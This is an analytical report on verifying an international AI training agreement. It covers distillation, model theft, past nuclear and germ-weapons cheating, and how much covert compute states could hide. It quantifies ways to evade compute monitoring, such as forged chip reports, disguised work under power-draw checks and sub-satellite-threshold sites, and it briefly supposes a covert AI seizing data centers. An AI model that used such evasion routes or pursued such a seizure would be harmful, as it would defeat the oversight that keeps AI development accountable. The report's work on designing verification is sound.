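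Lambert finds the gains uneven. A company that has no training method for some skill can improve very quickly by copying a model that has the skill, but researchers have also seen student models get worse after learning from a particular teacher model. And distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, which its developer needs chips to generate. Lambert concludes that distillation is probably not a crucial factor in how well Chinese companies train their models. But he wrote this in February, before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns of the summer.

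Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use in its experiments, from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over, and that the teacher model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic was studying its own product, so outside researchers should repeat the experiments before a verifier relies on them.

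Anthropic says Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, and the US government's AI testing center later rated it the most capable openly available model for hacking, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Zhipu also trained the model in other ways, and nobody has shown how good it would have been at hacking without the distilled answers, so the rating doesn't show how much distillation helped.

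The gap between the two countries' models gives a rougher indication. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. Distillation may have helped keep the gap that small, but Chinese models were still behind when he testified.

Companies can make distillation harder. Claude, for example, now shows users only summaries of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. CNN Chile reports that the company expects distillers to keep looking for ways around its defenses, and that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new ones. Distillers can also switch to another company's models. The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot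 relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, though IBTimes UK adds that no public technical evidence confirms this.

### What an agreement would change

If an agreement stopped all frontier training, there would be no models to steal newer than those that existed when it began. Stealing the best American model would close a gap of perhaps half a year for China, and it could do this only once. But the stolen model could remain among the best in the world for years, whereas without an agreement better models would soon overtake it.

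Under an agreement like Plan A, which lets progress continue in monitored data centers, thieves would have a series of new models to steal. If governments kept the most capable ones from the public, distillers couldn't access them, and theft would be the only way to get a copy. Verification could add to the risk, because a cluster that re-runs both countries' declared work might have to hold copies of both countries' models, and a thief who broke into it could take them all. Lohn also expects AI to help attackers, because it can keep probing a network's defenses until it finds the gaps, although he says the danger has so far been more hypothetical than real.

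An agreement would need to specify whether distilling models that stay on sale is allowed. Lohn says it is unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. The House committee wants Congress to define distillation as a controlled transfer of technology and prosecutors to treat it as industrial espionage. A treaty could go further by making each government responsible for its own companies and requiring sellers of AI services to verify their customers.

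A training limit would catch some distillation even without such a clause. If the student uses 100 billion weights per token, training it on 400 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and a run that size would need approval under the draft treaty. Training it on Alibaba's estimated total would take 0.9–2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and could break the treaty outright.

A company could also use another company's model to misreport how it uses its declared compute. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Serving those requests would take only about 56 H100e, assuming 10,000 tokens each. A company that did this on a much larger scale could report that its servers were busy with customers while using them to train. Re-running the requests on the company's own model would expose this.

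### The covert compute each route saves

To train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a state would need about 13,000 H100e for 90 days at the speed in the MIRI example. A state that steals the trained model avoids that run and all the experiments that led up to it. A state that distills another developer's model does not need the compute to generate the answers it trains on, because that model's owner supplies it.

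| Route | Compute saved | Compute still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 H100e for 90 days, plus experiments | 16 H100e for one copy, 3,200 for 10,000 agents |
| Distillation, 150 to 400 billion tokens | 300 to 800 H100e for 90 days | 1,000 H100e for one to three days, plus a base model |
| Distillation, 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens | 3,000 to 7,600 H100e for three months | 1,000 H100e for 11 to 26 days, plus a base model |

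Estimates of the compute saved by distillation are probably too low, because a state without a model as good as the teacher couldn't generate the same answers however many of its own chips it used. The state also wouldn't have to train the base model, since it could start from one that another developer has published.

Stealing a model saves the most and leaves the least evidence for a verifier to find. China could run 10,000 agents on a stolen model by leaving about 0.3% of its legal and domestic chips out of its declaration. Inspectors would need more than 1,000 random checks against a complete list of those chips to have a 95% chance of detecting the omission.

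## How past treaty violators hid programs and were found

No state has cheated on an AI treaty yet, so estimates of how cheating might go rest largely on calculation. But governments have cheated on nuclear, biological and missile agreements, and inspectors and historians later worked out how some of them did it. The useful questions about each case are what the state hid and how, how long the secret lasted, what exposed it, and what the state had gained by then.

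Most of the evidence comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly all states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews the agency's record. In the original system, a state listed its nuclear material and inspectors visited the listed sites to check the amounts. The IAEA had very little power to look for sites missing from the list.

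### Iraq's enrichment plants

A uranium bomb needs enriched uranium, which has a much higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret enrichment program. Its main method separated isotopes with huge electromagnets. Few outsiders were looking for this technique because the United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, where they checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order, while secret work went on in other buildings at the same site.

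Iraq's covert nuclear program lasted about nine years before the 1991 Gulf War led to its exposure. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) recounts that on the second day of the war, American officials claimed to have crippled what they thought was a small program. It was much larger than they thought and had suffered less damage. After the war, the UN gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, but Iraq still left the program out of its first declaration. An Iraqi engineer then described it to the Americans, and satellites showed large round objects leaving Tuwaitha. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the program's magnets out of a military base while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the program within weeks.

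The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, far short of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the agency counts as enough for one bomb. But in 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors were counting. Inspectors learned of this only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. A state with hidden chips could likewise combine a secret project with a sudden seizure of its declared chips.

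### Iran's sites and the broken count

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. It turned out to be an enrichment plant using centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate isotopes. By the time the IAEA reported on the program in 2003, Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years, using designs and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

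Under the rules Iran then followed, it didn't have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz secretly was arguably legal. Its clearer violation was testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium. Inspectors proved this by wiping surfaces with cloths and analyzing the dust. Iran delayed their access to one Tehran workshop for months and refurbished the building, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

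Iran built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the site in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it. Their intelligence services had watched the site for years. Inspectors found no centrifuges installed when they arrived in October, so Iran had not enriched uranium there before the site was exposed. But Iran kept both plants and continued enriching openly.

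Inspectors could no longer account for that uranium after June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimated that Iran had held about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA uses as its threshold for one bomb. In its reports through the end of 2025, the agency said it could not verify where this material was and had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of seals, cameras and records that links one inspection to the next.

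A chip register would be just as vulnerable. If a government expelled inspectors for three months, the inspectors could recount the remaining chips by serial number when they came back, but they would have no record of where the missing ones went. An agreement should therefore treat a long loss of access as a violation in itself.

### North Korea's plutonium and centrifuges

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but let inspectors in only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could test this because plutonium carries a clock. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium, which chemical separation removes. The ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241 therefore gives the time t since separation, in years:

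ratio = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated from spent fuel, and about 10% after two years. The ratios in samples from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, pointed to several separations over about three years. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste.

Inspections exposed North Korea's false declaration within a year of the first visits, but nobody forced the country to correct it. When the IAEA demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of past operations. US intelligence thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

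North Korea's enrichment program stayed hidden longer. The United States accused it of having one in 2002, based largely on its purchases and contacts with Khan's network. North Korea denied it, but in 2010 showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors had been at Yongbyon until April 2009, so North Korea had probably developed the machines elsewhere and moved them in. By 2010 it had left the treaty and tested two nuclear weapons.

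### The Soviet germ program and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. At about the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that developed germ weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but couldn't disprove it.

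The program stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had built factories that could produce anthrax by the ton. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

Large structures are harder to hide, as the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows. A 1972 treaty with the United States allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward, but this one was far inland. American satellites found it in 1983, a few years after construction started, and Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989, when it agreed to tear down the radar, which had never operated.

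| What the state hid | Main disguise | Time before exposure | What exposed it | Gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment | Undeclared sites, an outdated method | About 9 years | Defector, satellites and inspectors after a war | Plants and know-how, a few grams of weapon-usable uranium |
| Iran's centrifuge work, including Natanz | Workshops, undeclared imports | About 17 years | Exiles, then dust samples | Working centrifuges and a plant under construction |
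| Iran's Fordow plant | A mountain | At least 2 years in public, less to foreign intelligence | Intelligence services | An unfinished plant |
| North Korea's plutonium | False declaration | 2 to 3 years | Laboratory analysis, satellites | Possibly 1 or 2 bombs' worth |
| North Korea's enrichment | Undeclared sites | Several years to the first accusation | Purchases, then its own display | A plant with a reported 2,000 centrifuges |
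| Soviet germ weapons | Civilian drug research | About 15 years | Defector | Large-scale production |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Claim that it tracked satellites | About 4 years | Satellites | None |

### Which methods found them

Inspectors did best where a state had let them in and they had something physical to measure. They used laboratory analysis to expose North Korea's false declaration and dust samples to confirm Iran's tests. They did badly at finding sites nobody had told them about. Baker finds that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify undeclared sites, and that these tips seem irreplaceable. But intelligence agencies need inspectors too, because other governments may dismiss one country's secret evidence as biased. In a treaty between the United States and China with no neutral body, every tip would come from the country making the accusation.

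Satellites found the radar and helped expose the programs in Iraq, in North Korea and at Fordow, all of which involved construction or moving large objects. They helped much less with Biopreparat, because its laboratories looked like ordinary ones. Satellites are similarly limited in detecting data centers smaller than about 10,000 H100e.

Purchases exposed programs that needed unusual goods. In 2003 authorities stopped a shipment to North Korea of German aluminum tubes suitable for centrifuges. UN inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tons. In July 1995 it admitted to having made biological agents. But buying from many places can hide a program. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, an advocacy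 paper, quotes the inspector David Kay as saying in 1991 that every region of the world had contributed to Iraq's nuclear program.

Insiders provided the decisive evidence on Soviet germ weapons and important evidence on Iraq. The US National Academies call human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material, since few people look after such a store and they have little reason to communicate about it. Their examples include defectors from Iraq and North Korea, as well as Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's secret nuclear work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

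Verifiers could start using human sources sooner than most technical tools. Scher and Thiergart expect human sources to be ready within a year. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state can physically or digitally keep its staff from contacting a verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Scher proposes sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert AI project to catch researchers willing to join it and chip owners willing to supply it.

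The Soviet case shows the risk of relying on insiders to come forward. If only 1,000 of Biopreparat's staff understood its purpose and worked there for 15 years, and each had a 0.5% chance per year of telling a foreign government, about 75 would have done so. Only one senior insider is publicly known to have done so by 1989, which suggests a rate closer to one in 15,000 per year. At that rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 insiders would have a 12% chance of exposure in two years, while at the 0.5% rate exposure would be nearly certain. This is a rough calculation from a single case. Soviet citizens also had much less contact with foreigners than Chinese or American engineers do, and less prominent sources may have remained secret. Still, the case gives little reason to expect that an insider will always report a covert program, and even less if the program is a dispersed network that a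 few dozen technicians could run.

Insiders can also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball described mobile germ-weapons laboratories, and American officials repeated the story to the UN. He later admitted he had made it up. An AI whistleblower program that pays rewards would attract false reports too, so verifiers would need some physical evidence before acting.

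### The 15% figure and the cheats nobody caught

Clymer claims in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that intelligence agencies have historically counted covert assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15%. He uses the figure to argue that verifiers would struggle to notice if China diverted 5% of its compute, although he expects chips to be easier to count than missiles.

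That one sentence is the only source for the figure. Clymer doesn't name the agencies, weapons or years behind it, or explain how anyone learned the true numbers, so it should count as one analyst's rule of thumb. If it is right, half the estimates were off by more than 15%. For China's 1.2 million legal and domestic H100e, a 15% error is 180,000, three times the 60,000 that Clymer supposes China might hide.

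Individual cases vary widely:

- In June 1961 US intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, satellite pictures had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four.
- In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had believed. Their figure was therefore 27% too low.
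- An opinion piece in 19FortyFive claims that the United States undercounted Iran's missiles by more than 1,000, against a public estimate of 3,000 in 2022. Iran may have built some of the difference after that estimate.

Even defining an error is difficult. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* gives the hypothetical example of analysts who predict 500 Soviet missiles when there are 510, and raises the question of how large the gap must be before the estimate counts as wrong. One researcher's comparison of American, British and German intelligence on Cold War nuclear programs, published on the political science site Good Authority, found that the Americans did best. The researcher notes that knowing a country's technology and materials is enough to judge what it could build, but that even its leaders may not know whether they will build it.

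All these scores leave out programs that nobody discovered, and South Africa shows that this is a real problem. In 1993, as RAND recounts, it announced that it had built and dismantled a handful of nuclear weapons. Foreign governments had suspected a program since the 1970s, but the world learned the details because South Africa chose to disclose them. It had built the weapons before it joined the NPT, so the secret program was not a treaty violation. A state that violated a treaty, dismantled everything and kept quiet might never appear in the record.

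The same caution applies to Baker's most encouraging finding, that the strongest verification systems for nuclear materials, missiles and nuclear tests have had no known major failures. These systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating and detected all of them. That could mean they deter cheating or always catch it, but the record would look the same if the most skilled cheaters had gone undetected. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling has the same weakness.

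### Where chips are unlike bombs

Baker concludes that if governments develop inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable cost, verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become about as hard as nuclear verification, which they managed. AI verifiers have one important advantage, because chips come in units with serial numbers and inspectors can check whether each one is in its slot. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids that inspectors can only measure approximately. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error could lose track of 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

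Missiles are a closer parallel to chips. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, recovered Iraqi papers that listed all 819 Scud missiles bought from the Soviet Union and what became of each, by serial number. Iraq had reportedly never shown these papers to the UN, but UN inspectors had still accounted for all but two of the missiles, helped by the seller's figures. Inspectors could count chips the same way, using Nvidia's records. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that about a million chips would stay unexplained, or about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips. That is a smaller error than Clymer's figure for weapons, but still far more chips than a covert project needs.

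Chips are small compared with missiles and radars, but bulky compared with nuclear material. The uranium-235 for one bomb weighs 25 kilograms, while 100,000 H100e weigh about 1,000 metric tons and need a power supply, so the hardware for a large project is harder to hide than a finished bomb. Inspectors lose this advantage with smaller projects. Scher judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only conspicuous inputs and research needs relatively few chips.

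Purchases are a weaker clue for AI than for nuclear programs because thousands of companies want accelerators, while hardly anyone needs a centrifuge cascade. An order for 1,000 accelerators is unremarkable. War on the Rocks places AI computing between nuclear and biological technology. A large cluster is a visible industrial installation, like a nuclear plant, but like a biology laboratory it can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and the military, so finding one doesn't reveal a violation. Harack and colleagues conclude that states need cooperative checks as well as spying and satellites, because one state can't reliably see another's computations from outside.

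The largest difference between nuclear and AI cheating is the evidence left afterwards. Iran left uranium dust in a workshop even after refurbishing it, and inspectors could tell from North Korea's plutonium when chemists had separated it. A data center that has trained a forbidden model can erase its drives and run an ordinary chatbot the next day. Inspectors might still learn something from purchase records, power bills or staff, but they couldn't swab the chips to find out what they had computed. If they gave the 24 hours' notice that IAEA inspectors typically give, they could arrive to find only legal activity. Logs therefore have to leave the building while the work is going on, through devices that the verifier trusts.

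Uranium-235 is as dangerous after 20 years in a vault as when it was stored, but chips fail and newer ones outperform them. A covert AI project therefore has to keep buying hardware or use what it has quickly. If it keeps buying, verifiers have more purchases to notice. But most of the four cases took years to expose, and 12,000 hidden H100e could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about a day. An agency that found an AI project as quickly as the Americans found the Krasnoyarsk radar would probably arrive after the training had finished.

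Governments strengthened the IAEA only after Iraq's secret nuclear program had embarrassed it. Rules they agreed on in 1997 let inspectors visit almost any location in states that accept them, but many states still haven't. Baker recommends starting with a limited AI verification system whose legal powers are already broad enough to close gaps quickly. The IAEA's 2022 verification budget was about $150 million, the price of fewer than 5,000 H100s, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to verifying an AI agreement.

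## How much covert compute would matter, and how fast it could be gathered

A state planning to cheat would compare the routes by how many chips each delivers, how soon, and what might expose it to detection. For routes that draw on existing chips, the yields below assume China's legal and domestic stock of 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Route | Possible yield, H100e | Time to assemble | Main signature | Evidence |
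|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving chips out of the first count | 12,000 for each 1% | None after the declaration | Serial numbers in sellers' records with no chip to match | Arithmetic, no treaty case |
| Hoarding before a deal | 60,000 | Up to a year | Deliveries with no data center to match | Arithmetic on an assumed 5% |
| False chip failures | 12,000 a year for each extra percentage point | Years | "Dead" chips that work | Arithmetic |
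| Smuggling | Up to 141,000 through one front company, about 480,000 a year in all | One to two years | Orders too large for the buyer's power supply | Indictments, guilty pleas, a model with a wide range |
| Renting abroad | 750 for each data center under the US rule, perhaps hundreds of thousands without it | Days or weeks | Payment records | Good on the practice, weak on the total |
| Secret factory | 180,000 a year | Three to five years before the first chips | Missing lithography machines | Assumed yields, no known case |
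| Finishing stored dies | 225,000 | Months | Memory purchases | A guess at how many dies remain |
| Gaming cards | 13,000 to 63,000 | Months to a year | Bulk orders, 136 megawatts | Calculation, small tests |
| National supercomputers | 5,700 to 21,000 each | Days | Scientists whose jobs stop | Published specifications and training runs |
| Disguised work on declared chips | 57,000 | Days | Servers with unexplained spare capacity | Tests of separate parts |
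| Forged chip reports | 12,000 | Months of preparation, then two weeks | Broken seals | Laboratory attacks |

The table leaves out dispersed training, hidden data centers and stolen models, because none of them adds any chips.

The figure for disguised work assumes that inspectors can account for 95% of what the declared chips do. With power readings alone, they could account for much less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from measurements on Nvidia A100s that a cheat who matched the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machines' declared capacity. On 1.14 million declared H100e, that is about 470,000 H100e. The share falls to 5.9%, or 67,000 H100e, under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

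### Why the yields don't add up

Excluding rentals and the secret factory, the largest yields a state could collect within about two years add up to roughly 940,000 H100e. The real total would be much lower because many of these chips are counted more than once. A state that hoards 60,000 before a deal must also omit them from its first count, so they appear in two rows. Stored dies need the same high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's legal production. Forged reports and disguised training both use declared chips, and a chip can do only one forbidden job at a time.

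Each additional route also increases the chance of exposure. If each has an independent 20% chance of exposing the project, the chance of staying hidden falls from 80% with one route to 33% with five. The routes would probably share money, staff and buildings, so investigators who uncovered one might follow it to the others.

A careful government would therefore rely on one or two large sources. China's best source may be its smuggled chips, since sellers' records don't show who owns them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, and hiding three-quarters of them would give a covert project about 500,000. Many are presumably running in companies' data centers, so the government would have to take them from firms that depend on them.

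Other ways of reaching 500,000 are slower. Smugglers working at their estimated 2025 pace would need about a year. The secret factory described earlier would reach that number in its seventh year. Reporting one extra percentage point of chip failures would take more than 40 years.

The state also needs somewhere to run the chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months is usually considered very impressive. A secret builder would probably be slower, because xAI could order openly from any supplier. If the state kept every site below 10 megawatts, the size at which satellites start to find data centers reliably, it would need about 59 sites with Blackwell chips or about 147 with Huawei's.

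### What 500,000 hidden chips could train

Suppose the chips train one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, on 16-bit numbers at 30% utilization:

500,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is a cautious figure. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips would give 3.8 × 10²⁷ at the 50% utilization in the MIRI example, or 3.1 × 10²⁷ at the 40% that Berg and Ho assume. But splitting the run over 59 sites would waste more than half of the work if Epoch's rule for distributed training holds at that scale, leaving about 5 × 10²⁶.

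The cautious figure is 55 times the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4, and about three times the 4 × 10²⁶ that Berg and Ho give for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025. Developers have probably used more since then. At the fivefold yearly growth Epoch found, the largest runs would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by early 2029, about 200 times what the covert project could do in 90 days.

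Whether the project breaks an agreement by a wide margin depends on the agreement's compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in several proposals. The lowest is 10²⁴ FLOP, in the MIRI draft. A proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre ban it above 10²⁷. The table uses the cautious speed.

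| Hidden stock | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 days | 39 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 9 hours | 4 days | 13 months |
| 500,000 H100e | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2 hours | 19 hours | 11 weeks |
| 1.5 million H100e | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 26 days |

A state with 10,000 hidden chips could break the limit in the MIRI draft within a week, but those chips would be almost useless for breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A lower limit provides more safety if it holds, but a much smaller project can break it.

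### Why the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents of compute. The world has around 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has 0.25% of all compute and 0.5% of the research compute. The team expects the project to advance slowly because they think compute is a key driver of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's conclusion that a project with the 1.5% of chips that escape tracking would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster) that gave it a decisive advantage.

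The plan's critics found this hard to believe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in about 2030 without a deal, so developers are roughly a year away from it when the restrictions take full effect. One reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

A rough calculation shows how it could. The group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, a figure that Tom Davidson cites in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Fivefold for every tenfold means that speed grows with compute to the power of 0.7:

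covert time = leader's time × (leader's compute ÷ covert compute)^0.7

The covert project should be compared with a single leading developer, since the world's researchers don't all work on one project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times its current compute. If the leader in 2029 has a fifth of the 100 million research chips, it will have 20 million, 40 times as many as the covert project.

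| Covert stock | Leader's advantage | Time to do one year of the leader's work |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 200 times | 41 years |
| 500,000 H100e (the scenario) | 40 times | 13 years |
| 1.5 million H100e (Plan A's median for diverted chips) | 13 times | 6 years |
| 2.8 million H100e (the top of its range) | 7 times | 4 years |

At 500,000 H100e the rule agrees with the claim of more than a decade, but at 1.5% of the world's chips, or 3 million, it gives less than four years. The rule is less detailed than the team's model, and it ignores chip failures and the chance that someone finds the project. Still, the conclusion depends heavily on the size of the hidden stock, which the team is unsure about. A plan that lasts until 2040 has a comfortable margin against the project in the scenario, but a much smaller one against the largest projects the team thinks possible.

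### Leaked algorithms

The calculation assumes that the covert project does its own research, but under Plan A it could read everyone else's. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that companies would publish how they train their models, including architectures and training methods. Only the data centers that serve customers could keep their work private. He wants this openness to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices.

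Better algorithms make hidden chips more valuable. The MIRI draft assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what took about 10²⁹ FLOP at the start. If governments slow the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the same run would achieve what took about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The AI Futures Project responds that its policy of adding compute while holding back new algorithms would leave less to leak. It also argues that some improvements don't spread easily, such as large libraries of training tasks, software written for particular chips, and methods that work only at great scale. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress doesn't spread easily.

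Keeping discoveries secret has problems too. A critic of the plan suggested withholding them from the public while American and Chinese officials sat in each other's labs. A reply in the discussion following the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Those two governments are also the most likely to have large covert projects.

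A breakthrough of that kind would undermine the comparison with 200 million chips. One reader argued that a human brain needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, so 500,000 chips could run half a million human-level minds if an algorithm ever matched the brain's efficiency. Estimates of the brain's computing speed are very uncertain, and a member of the team replied that sudden breakthroughs using far less compute than the frontier have been rare. Their rarity is a fair reason to think one unlikely in any given year, but the chance is higher over the ten years that Plan A has to last.

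### Experiments and AI workers

A covert project has no customers to serve, so a state that hid 500,000 chips could use all of them for research. Legal developers use much of their compute to serve the public, and Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could require companies to use 80% of theirs that way. Comparing the hidden chips with the world's whole stock therefore exaggerates the gap in research compute.

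Much of that research would be experiments rather than one enormous run. An experiment on 1,000 H100e for a day takes about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP at the cautious speed, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft treaty. If the project set aside 250,000 chips for experiments, it could run 250 of that size at once and about 91,000 in a year. The draft separately limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10²³ FLOP. Using all its chips, the project could pass that limit in 11 minutes.

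The other 250,000 chips could run AI systems as researchers. At the rate used earlier for a stolen model with a trillion weights, they would support about 780,000 agents. There would be only a third of a chip per agent for testing ideas, so most agents would have to work on theory, write code or wait. Adding agents would not help much unless the project also added chips for experiments. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that compute would limit a covert project even if it had plenty of capable workers.

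Berg and Ho note that developers also test a new scale with smaller runs first, and that this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. A covert team would have to run these tests with fewer people and without outside help. It could practice on declared chips, though, if the agreement allowed training at a smaller scale.

A state that only wants AI agents for hacking or weapons research can manage with a few thousand chips and doesn't need to catch up with anyone, so a covert stock of that size isn't safe just because it is a small share of the world's total.

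### When other countries have fewer chips

A covert project of 100,000 chips would have 0.05% of the world's compute in the Plan A scenario. If governments had instead dismantled most of their chips and the factories that make them, the same 100,000 chips could be one of the largest stocks in the world. A member of the AI Futures team described a scenario that might follow, in which by 2040 the world has learned to live without AI chips, talks about restarting AI development are stuck, and a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. The project is a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else is close.

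If a tenth of a covert project's remaining chips failed each year, 100,000 chips would shrink to about 35,000 in ten years. If algorithms became 10 to 100 times more efficient over that time, those 35,000 would do the work that 350,000 to 3.5 million chips could have done at the start.

A defender of dismantling argued more convincingly that a secret superintelligence would still need factories, robots and data centers to turn its lead into power, and that if these didn't already exist, other governments would see it building them. Under Plan A they do exist, and a covert project with the smartest AI could plan the seizure of a few percent of the enormous legal clusters and move its AI there. So the same hidden compute would give a larger technical lead after dismantling than under Plan A, but fewer ways to exploit it.

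The MIRI draft is in between, since it keeps existing chips but halts large training runs. A covert project would compete with developers who had stopped such runs, so its share of the world's chips would indicate little about how much it mattered. This supports the drafters' concern with absolute numbers.

### Agreements signed late

All these calculations assume that developers are about a year from an intelligence explosion when the deal begins. If they are only three months away, the covert project needs a little over three years instead of 13. If they are one month away, it needs about 13 months, and a government might hide it for that long without much difficulty, since several past weapons programs stayed secret for years.

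The AI Futures team considers covert projects much more worrying if an agreement starts deep into the intelligence explosion, and its scenario starts one year before AI can automate coding. But Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, while the scenario's monitoring infrastructure is ready in 2030. If his median is right, a deal on the scenario's calendar would come too late to have the margin that the scenario gives it.

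### Breaking out with declared chips

A state willing to cheat openly has far more chips to use. In the example with 60,000 hidden H100e and 1.14 million declared ones, the hidden chips would need 21 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the cautious speed, while the declared ones would need about five weeks. Before starting, the state would have to expel the inspectors, reconnect any fast cables they had removed and disable the limits on its chips. If the verifier had taken the cables away or destroyed them, replacing them could take longer than the training run.

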